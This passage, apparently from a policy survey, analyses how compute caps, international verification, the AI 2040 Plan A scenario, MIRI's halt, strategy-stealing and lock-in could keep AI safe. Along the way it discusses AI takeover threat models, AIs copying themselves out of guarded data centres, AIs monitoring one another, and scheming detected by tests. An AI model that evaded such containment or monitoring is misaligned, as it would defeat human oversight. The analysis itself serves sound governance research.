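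Someone then has to check what the chips are doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that countries may be much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. It also describes a simpler rule that would allow only one joint international project to do certain kinds of advanced AI development. Some uses of AI are much harder to inspect than data centres. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, predicts that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. AI inspectors that report only whether a country is complying would help most for these uses, if both sides could trust them.

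The last requirement is a way to respond to cheating. A government that finds a secret data centre could impose sanctions, resume its own research or bomb the building. AIs could estimate how far the secret project had got, but people would have to decide what to do. One critic of AI 2040 expects governments to commit violations that are too small, or too easily denied, to justify retaliation. For example, they might hide forbidden research inside data centres that inspectors already monitor.

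### How a limit on computing decays

Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁷ operations, because that is how much it takes to reach the most dangerous capability the treaty allows. Researchers then find more efficient methods, and the same capability needs fewer operations. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the limit that would be equally strict after t years is

C(t) = 10²⁷ / gᵗ.

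An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do roughly 10²² useful training operations in a year. The table shows the limit and about how many H100s could reach it in a year.

| Years | Limit if g = 3 | Chips needed | Limit if g = 6 | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 10²⁷ | 80,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 9,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
| 5 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 330 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 10 |
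| 10 | 1.7 × 10²² | 1 or 2 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1, for half a day |

At first, anyone cheating would need a large data centre. After five years, 330 chips would be enough at the slower rate and ten at the faster one. Ten chips would fit in a cupboard. Better chips would reduce these numbers further.

Nobody knows exactly how fast the computing needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. Their range of five to fourteen months implies a yearly factor between about 1.8 and 5.3. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also gives a figure of about three. In late 2025, researchers at the institute Epoch AI produced higher estimates, which they considered broadly consistent with earlier ones. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI argued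 that the cost of matching a capability somebody has already demonstrated might fall as much as sixtyfold a year. Part of that speed may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which developers couldn't do if nobody was allowed to build the larger ones.

A cap might itself slow this decay, since many new methods help only very large models and researchers need large experiments to find them. But if the requirement keeps falling at anything like these rates, governments will have to lower the limit until it covers universities, then small businesses, and eventually people at home. A lasting cap must therefore also slow research. If efficiency improved at a quarter of the usual speed, the limit would take twenty years to fall as far as it otherwise would in five. A limit on training also misses some progress. The Centre for Future Generations notes that models can give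 better answers if they use more computing to produce them.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed public proposal for a cap is the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040: Plan A, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The writers stipulate that America makes wise choices, whereas other countries in the scenario follow their own interests and cheat if that benefits them.

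*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, describes a scenario set in the late 2020s. An American president sees that AI is getting out of control but fears that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. The president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. Each country declares its computing power, and the world stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under common rules.

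The two countries trace about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres. Each country lets the other inspect its centres. Alexander says the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. According to the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

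The agreement has four principles:

- **Buy time.** The countries ban rapid intelligence explosions. They agree on a ceiling for AI capability and raise it together.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish their training methods and what goes on in their research data centres, but keep customers' conversations private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous work and learn what values a company is giving its AIs.
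- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no firm or president controls the only army of expert AIs.
- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the chips added since it began, so that nobody can race faster than before. America might put its new data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and China might put its own in Canada. Each could then destroy the other's chips without attacking its territory.

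In this forecast, the countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, while everyone else lives on a generous payment from the state. If the forecast is right, people could keep most of AI's benefits under a cap, which should make the cap easier to defend politically.

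The expert AIs begin work on alignment before anyone fully trusts them. They stay in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Researchers use this period to make the expert AIs honest and cooperative, then have huge numbers of them study how to align superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks a billion aligned AIs working at a hundred times human speed could plausibly finish in a few years, but he doubts humans alone could do it in ten.

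The scenario's writers think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A. In the interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if they do. Together, these estimates give a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. The estimates aren't very stable. Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely adoption is, and he discusses why in a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

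### A longer run-up to a handoff

Plan A is meant to hold AI below superintelligence only temporarily. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review, the plan's long-term aim is to give control to AIs that people are fairly sure have human interests at heart, which the scenario's writers guess will happen in 2040. The reviewer adds that the writers seem careful not to say this handover would be wise.

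In Alexander's version of this handoff, aligned AIs take over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, such as control of nuclear weapons, while people keep the policy layer. A president could still set taxes, but if he ordered a nuclear attack as part of a coup, the AIs would refuse. The intelligence explosion begins soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the story. If the AIs thought they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would let them wait.

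Alexander gives several reasons against first holding AI at one level for fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to end. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. A long pause also gives secret projects more time to succeed, and better chips and methods make them easier to hide. Wars, engineered pandemics and other dangers also continue during the pause.

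An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, a 28 percent chance of lasting 25, and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a hundred. To have an even chance of lasting a century, an agreement would need a yearly risk of collapse below 0.7 percent.

Plan A therefore gives the third answer, that early AI must align its successors, but it allows years for the work instead of the company's six months. The company's AIs might be much more likely to succeed on that schedule. Plan A also lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If alignment took forty years, the countries would be relying on the kind of long cap that Alexander expects to fail.

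### Efficient algorithms and secret projects

The most common objection in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement is that somebody may discover a method so efficient that superintelligence no longer needs a large data centre. The human brain suggests this is possible, since it does the work of a top expert on about 20 watts. A commenter on the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that a computer needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a brain. The scenario's median estimate for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of discovery, is 1.5 million H100s. With brain-like efficiency, those chips could run between 1.5 million and 6 million human-level minds.

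One critic would restrict publication, as governments do for nuclear weapons research. Only people with security clearance would learn about advanced methods, and leaking them would be a serious crime. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their methods. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy might help but would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. He is open to stricter rules if governments later want them.

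Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't make an agreement stable after the discovery. Both governments would know the method, and each could run a superintelligence in secret. They would hold back only if each feared its own AI too much to run it, even while suspecting that the other might. A government could agree to inspections with much less fear than that.

According to the scenario, transparency should slow research as well as expose it, because a company gains less from discovering a better method if its competitors can copy it at once. Critics answer that the first company to use the method still gets an advantage. One commenter says Romeo Dean has conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation.

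A sceptical commenter imagines how such regulation might work. An Indian company publishes a way to make its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that it also makes the AI more intelligent, but the description is too vague for them to tell. By the time American regulators raise this with India, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that it may encourage scheming. The American president must now threaten other governments over an ambiguous test score while also dealing with a war and environmental complaints about a floating data centre. The commenter doubts that such a system could do more than halve the speed of progress. On the earlier figures, halving it would double the time before the limit on computing fell to any given level.

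The scenario's writers are less worried about secret projects than their critics are about efficient algorithms. The writers estimate, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving America clear proof, if it began a year before the deal. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the rest of the world has around 200 million. A reader calculated that this project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The scenario's writers prefer AI to advance through more chips rather than better algorithms because a secret project can copy published algorithms but can't copy chips.

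However, this creates what the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". If the deal broke down, countries could switch all the chips they had built for ordinary business to AI research. Kokotajlo thinks there might be ten or even a hundred times as many chips as before the deal, which is why Plan A includes destroying the new ones. But a government that had just decided to race would want to protect its chips, and nobody could destroy the improved methods that companies had already published.

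### Plan S and MIRI's halt

AI 2040 also sketches an alternative, Plan S, a shutdown of advanced AI development that supporters hope would last more than 25 years. It favors Plan A mainly because it expects any shutdown agreement to collapse eventually and the race to resume. But Kokotajlo calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

Some readers want to make the agreement's collapse less dangerous by dismantling the AI chip industry. Countries would destroy many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that print the finest circuits. One supporter thinks that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take ten to twenty years, during which governments could negotiate a new agreement. China's efforts to make its own circuit-printing machines suggest that such work is slow. A commenter dates the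 start of those efforts to about 2019 and cites a Reuters report that China had completed a prototype in 2025, hadn't yet produced working chips with it, and hoped to do so by 2028.

Kokotajlo's main worry is that a few hidden chips would matter much more in a world with hardly any others. A secret project with 100,000 of them might improve its methods tenfold or a hundredfold over ten years and come close to superintelligence while everyone else had almost no advanced AI. The supporter replied that AI chips wear out after about five years, and that spies would probably find the project. Its AI would also have few robots or data centres to take over. This is a good reason not to fear a slow military build-up, but a weaker reason not to fear a superintelligence that could do its damage with a virus.

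A staff member at Lightcone, a nonprofit that worked on AI 2040, suggests a middle course between the two plans. Governments would severely limit the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue, though it would slow because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. He thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself. The chip limits would have to slow research a great deal, because at the usual rate of progress, the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or about 14 million times in fifteen years.

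MIRI's draft of an international agreement would set a much lower cap than Plan A. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of what the leading models of 2023 used, and ban research that could bring superintelligence closer. MIRI admits that its agreement would give up useful AI, end America's technological lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian government, but considers this less dangerous than racing.

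The lower limit gives governments a larger margin of safety, but that margin shrinks just as fast. After five years at the threefold rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10²⁶ did at the start. A halt lasting "for as long as necessary" would therefore depend more and more on the ban on research. That ban is harder to enforce than a limit on computing, because inspectors can count chips, but detecting ideas that researchers discuss in private would require far more intrusive surveillance.

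Either kind of halt might still lower risk permanently if people used the time well. But if a shutdown let countries keep building more chips, and more efficient ones, the next race could be faster. One critic of Plan S would therefore also ban research on better chips.

### Using the time to improve people

MIRI's leaders hope that more intelligent humans could solve alignment during a halt. Making people more intelligent might involve choosing or editing the genes of embryos, or changing the brains of adults. An advocate in the AI 2040 discussion thinks genetic methods are very likely to raise the resulting children's intelligence by the equivalent of 30 IQ points, and fairly likely to raise it by 45 to 90.

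These children would have to grow up first. If the technology took ten years to develop and they began serious research at 22, they would start contributing in 32 years. That might be soon enough if a halt lasted well beyond 25 years, but in Plan A they would be no older than three or four when superintelligence arrived. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but a researcher who once proposed editing genes in adult brains now says his proposal was far too optimistic and would need major breakthroughs.

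Kokotajlo doubts that enhancing human intelligence matters as much as its supporters think. He points out that many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent, and that enhanced people might race faster. His opponent thinks most enhanced people would see the danger and try to stop the rest. Kokotajlo also thinks raising the whole population's intelligence by 45 points would take at least forty years, and probably more than sixty.

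Another possibility is brain emulation, the copying of human brains onto computers. The AI 2040 roadmap gives a very uncertain estimate that this would take three to five years with help from expert AIs. If that's right, it could be done during Plan A's pause. Researchers would have to reproduce how a brain's cells behave as well as map the connections between them. The copies could improve themselves into something as dangerous as superintelligence, so a cap would have to cover them too.

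### How likely an agreement is

In October 2025, before AI 2040 appeared, Greenblatt published his own scale of plans, labelled A to E by how hard governments and companies try to prevent an AI takeover.

| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement slows AI, perhaps for ten years |
| B | The US government helps American companies gain one to three years for safety |
| C | The leading company spends much of its lead of a few months on safety |
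| D | The leading company won't spend much of its lead, but a small group of its staff work on the danger |
| E | Almost nobody at the leading company makes a serious effort |

Greenblatt estimated that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, and they don't show that signing an agreement would reduce the risk by that much, because people in a world where governments could agree would probably be more careful in other ways too. The company in the example is in the Plan C situation, so its AIs might do more good by helping to bring about Plan A than by working on alignment research for all six months.

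By the end of 2026, America and China had begun to talk about AI but had not announced anything like a cap. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September, Axios reported that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. A few days after the announcement, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

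Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers depend so heavily on American advances that slowing American progress would slow theirs too. If he is right, America could begin without a treaty, but it would still need China's agreement to hold AI at one level for long.

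## Stable end states that include superintelligence

Most people who propose a cap on AI expect to lift it one day, and the world will then contain superintelligence. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, lists four ways to keep anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence. In each, a careful developer is in the lead and has already handed the work to trustworthy AIs.

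1. The AIs find an alignment method that works at every level of capability, and the developer gives it to competitors.
2. The developer stays ahead of every competitor.
3. Governments regulate competitors, either by barring them from building advanced AI or by making everyone use safe methods.
4. The developer stops its competitors by force or sabotage.

Which of these can work depends largely on the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make an AI aligned as well as capable. The first needs a low tax, because Greenblatt and Larsen expect developers who are racing hard to ignore a safety method that takes a lot of extra resources.

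A developer that relies on staying ahead can sustain a higher tax, but only for a while. If it is L months ahead and gives up a fraction τ of its progress for safety while its rival gives up nothing, the rival catches up after L/τ months. With a six-month lead, the rival catches up in five years if the tax is 10 percent and in one year if it is 50 percent. If safety took ten times as much work as capability, the rival would catch up in less than seven months. The developer could still win if it used that time to get technology that no rival could threaten. Greenblatt and Larsen imagine very fast progress in software followed by very fast progress in nanotechnology, which is the building of molecular-scale machines.

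Regulation makes a high alignment tax bearable because competitors face it too. But the higher the tax, the more a company gains by cheating, so inspectors have to be better at catching it. A developer that stops its rivals by force needn't worry about how high the tax is for them, but it must still be able to align its own AI at some level of tax.

### Many aligned AIs

If aligning a superintelligence takes little extra effort, the world could end up with many aligned ones, each protecting the person, company or government it serves. Somebody would probably still build a misaligned one. If two hundred developers each had a 1 percent chance of neglecting the safety method, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one did. The aligned AIs would therefore need to be able to withstand misaligned ones.

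Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption gives a reason to think they could. The name comes from a game theory argument which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it, because an extra move never hurts.

Christiano assumes that for anything an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent. If the unaligned AI can make money by trading shares, so can the humans' own AI. Suppose unaligned AI starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and humans have the other 99. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as well placed as the unaligned AI, and by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as that AI. Humans would then keep 99 percent of the influence.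 Christiano also requires this influence to be flexible, meaning that humans can decide later what to use it for, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may be able to build clever AIs but not aligned ones, in which case they can't copy what an unaligned AI does. Other problems would remain even after people had solved alignment:

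- Humans are fragile. An AI that doesn't need food or air could threaten to release a plague, and its human opponents couldn't make an equivalent threat.
- Humans are open to persuasion. If an AI does whatever its user wants, an enemy can redirect it by manipulating the user.
- A minority can make threats that a majority can't copy. If 1 percent of the agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 percent gain nothing by threatening the same.
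- Humans also care about the present. If the AI spends everything it has on influencing the future and humans spend a tenth, the AI's share of influence rises from 1 percent to about 9.

Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true. He adds that a large majority can often simply stop a minority from doing harm, without copying what it does. One critic objected that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will lose to an AI with no such user. Christiano replied that he meant AI that acts on what its user would want after reflection, for example by making money while leaving the user in control of it. Another worry is that even if everyone has equally good AI, people who want to expand as fast as possible may outgrow people who want to stop and think.

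Strategy-stealing concerns shares of influence, but even a 99 percent share is no use to people if a plague kills them. Having many aligned AIs makes the world secure only if they can also defend it against a small, well-equipped group of attackers.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay for speeding up technology that favours defence. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, more secure computers and tools that help people with opposing views agree on which online posts are misleading. He wants defences that don't put anyone in charge of everybody else, and he cites Switzerland as a place where mountains have helped freedom by making the country hard to conquer.

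Buterin would not rely on defence alone. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI machines would need signed permission from several international bodies every week to keep running. The permission would cover all the machines or none, so the bodies couldn't use it to favour one company. So even this decentralised plan includes a little central authority.

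### One authority

Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligence. A developer that outran or defeated all its competitors could become a singleton. A singleton might leave nearly everything to local governments and act only to prevent catastrophes.

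Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which he set out in a 2019 paper, is the main argument that the world may need something like this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

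- States can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion with metal, glass and a battery. Suppose that one person in 100 million, or about eighty people worldwide, would use a weapon able to end civilization. If the police had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of them, there would still be a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeded. If the police had a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each, the risk would be 0.8 percent. But if eighty more such people appeared every decade, the world would face that risk again each decade, which is nearly as dangerous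 as a steady risk of 1 percent per decade.

Bostrom thinks that extremely effective policing and global governance would together deal with the widest range of such technologies. The policing might require AI to watch everyone all the time, and he recognises that this could help a tyrant. He claims to have shown only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

The economist Robin Hanson has warned that a world government could commit collective suicide. When there are many independent powers, some may survive a mistake that ruins the others, but everyone would share a singleton's mistakes. Bostrom's definition of devastation also includes disasters that kill 15 percent of humanity. These would be terrible, but people might recover from them, so the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Its supporters also want surveillance in place before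 anyone invents a technology that could devastate civilization, when nobody can know whether surveillance is necessary or whether a defensive invention would have been enough.

### How AI could make institutions last

A singleton or a treaty has to outlast its founders. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an AGI-based institution could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, far longer than any past institution has lasted.

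A lasting institution would first have to preserve its founders' goals. People argue about what old constitutions mean because nobody can ask the founders. But an institution could store AIs that understood what its founders intended and consult them about each new case. Suppose a treaty bans unaligned superintelligence, and two centuries later a laboratory grows a superhuman mind from living cells. A stored copy of the AI that helped negotiate the treaty could judge whether the ban covers this mind.

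The institution would also have to prevent its records from decaying. This is easy with digital information, because a machine can compare several copies and replace any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption every year, independently of the others. With five copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once every 100,000 years, so the original would almost certainly be lost within a million years. With eleven copies, that would happen about once every two billion years, and the chance of losing the original within a million years would be less than one in two thousand.

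This works only for errors that appear after the founding. If the stored AI misunderstood the treaty from the start, all eleven copies would have the same misunderstanding. AIs working in the world also have to learn new things, which might change their goals. The stored copies would therefore have to check the working AIs' decisions, and the institution would have to replace any working AI whose goals had drifted.

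The third requirement is enforcement. AI police and soldiers would not grow old or lose interest in the cause, and a general could not lead them in a mutiny if they were loyal to the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opposition could then interrupt the institution. Keeping copies in many places protects against most disasters. The institution would need power to resist intelligent opponents, so the three imagine most of the world's economic and military powers founding it together and giving it the means to defend itself.

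If this is right, institutions can preserve their goals far better than a long chain of human successors could. But this requires AIs that pursue the goals the founders write down, so the argument holds only if someone has solved alignment. Otherwise, the same methods could preserve the goals of a misaligned AI.

#### Security or tyranny

A dictator could use all of these mechanisms, including stored AIs to interpret his wishes after his death. Such a regime differs from existential security in what the institution preserves, who can change it, and whether people can safely argue for a change.

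A secure world could preserve a short list of prohibitions, such as bans on building unaligned superintelligence and on releasing engineered plagues, and leave everything else open. It would also need a way to correct the list. Suppose any change needs 80 percent support in two votes held twenty years apart. If panic or propaganda produces a mistaken majority of that size in one vote out of ten, and the votes are independent, a mistake would pass both only one time in a hundred. People who still see a fault in the list after twenty years could correct it. Twenty years would be far too long to wait if the list were about to cause a disaster, so the institution enforcing the list might need emergency powers, but a would-be dictator would try to use those powers to take control.

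The voting rule would be worthless if people were afraid to criticise the list. The AIs that enforce it would have to refuse anyone's orders to punish critics, falsify votes or serve one faction. People would have to build in these refusals before giving the AIs power, because a dictator would not add them later.

Lock-in doesn't require a dictator. In the epilogue to AI 2040, every person receives a share of outer space to settle, under common rules against slavery and torture. A commenter predicted that as soon as AI can do it, some religious believers will ask their assistants to keep them faithful forever. Others might then copy them to prove their loyalty. Another participant doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years, and suggested a worldwide rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.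 The rule seems a better answer than expecting the settlers' beliefs to change, because that expectation relies on how beliefs changed in the past, when nobody had an AI that could keep them fixed.

### Losing influence to obedient AIs

A world of many aligned AIs could also fail without any attack or seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do the work, and that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

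Their argument starts from why these systems serve people. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people. A company has to offer conditions that workers will accept, and a state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Nobody has seen how an economy or a state behaves when it doesn't need people.

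AI could remove that need. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat one that waits for human managers to approve each choice. Firms and individuals also have less reason to pay for training in skills that AI is about to replace, which speeds up the replacement. All of this can happen with AIs that obey their owners, because the owners want them to do this work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may struggle to protect people's economic position by law, because the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. AI may also give the state more influence over what voters believe.

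People might not notice at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy doubles every year, as it roughly does in AI 2040, while consumers' spending grows by 20 percent a year. After five years they can buy two and a half times as much, but their share of all spending has fallen from 70 percent to about 5 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't even meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

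One reply is that aligned AIs can compete on people's behalf. If two groups have equally able AIs, but one group has to keep its humans alive and let them make the final decisions about how to use its resources, that group's AIs can still gain power in all the same ways as the other's. Keeping a few people alive would take almost none of a very advanced economy's resources. This is the strategy-stealing argument again, and it is a good answer to the claim that human control must be too expensive to survive. But strategy-stealing helps people who own companies or land much more than people who have only their labour to sell. If those people don't get a share of the wealth before their labour loses its value, they will have very little for an AI to use on their behalf.

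Honest AIs could also warn their users early, which would help voters and governments see what was happening. But a company that acted on the warnings while its competitors ignored them would lose customers, so the warnings would have to lead to common rules, such as a guaranteed share of the economy's output for every person. Obedient AIs might be able to enforce such a rule for a very long time, so the technology that makes lock-in possible could also protect people's influence.

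*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People might be able to interrupt that progress, but they would have to act early. In AI 2040, near-human AI has replaced most workers before superintelligence arrives, and those workers depend on a government that no longer needs their work.

Kulveit and colleagues believe nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They make a strong case that alignment with individual users doesn't guarantee a good future for humanity. Their case that people would fail to act is weaker, because voters would still have their ordinary powers when disempowerment began and would have very capable advisers.

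### How the end states compare

The table rates the four end states on the five tests. The ratings are judgements and assume each plan has worked at first. Shared regulation here means rules that many countries enforce together. If regulators allow only one company to build advanced AI, the result is closer to the second column.

| Test | Alignment spread to all | One developer ahead | Shared regulation | Rivals stopped by force |
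|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops new builders | Mixed: defence must beat attack | Good, once dominant | Good, while inspections work | Good, once dominant |
| Survives replacement | Good: one bad successor needn't ruin everyone | Mixed: one line of successors | Mixed: governments may leave | Mixed: one line of successors |
| Handles other dangers | Mixed: weak if attacks are easy | Good | Mixed: covers only what the rules name | Good |
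| Lets people correct errors | Mixed: easy locally, hard worldwide | Poor, unless it shares control | Good, if amendment is possible | Poor |
| Avoids permanent dystopia | Mixed: people may lose influence | Mixed: depends on who controls it | Good, if power stays shared | Poor: starts with a seizure of power |

To spread alignment to everyone, the company's near-human AIs would have to find a cheap alignment method, or build successors that find one, and then persuade competitors that it works. They could also prepare defences, such as verified software, against the misaligned systems that somebody will build anyway. These defences would eventually need aligned superintelligence, because attackers would become too capable for near-human AI to stop.

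A developer that wants to stay ahead also needs superintelligence, since a rival will build it if the developer doesn't. Near-human AI gives the developer a start by helping to build and check the next generation of AI. A developer that used force might defeat its present rivals with less capable AI, but as computing became cheaper, it would probably need an aligned superintelligence to keep new rivals from appearing.

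Near-human AI could do the most by itself in regulation, by helping governments negotiate and enforce the rules. Somebody has to align superintelligence if the rules allow it, but if they forbid it, people could do without an aligned superintelligence for as long as the ban holds.
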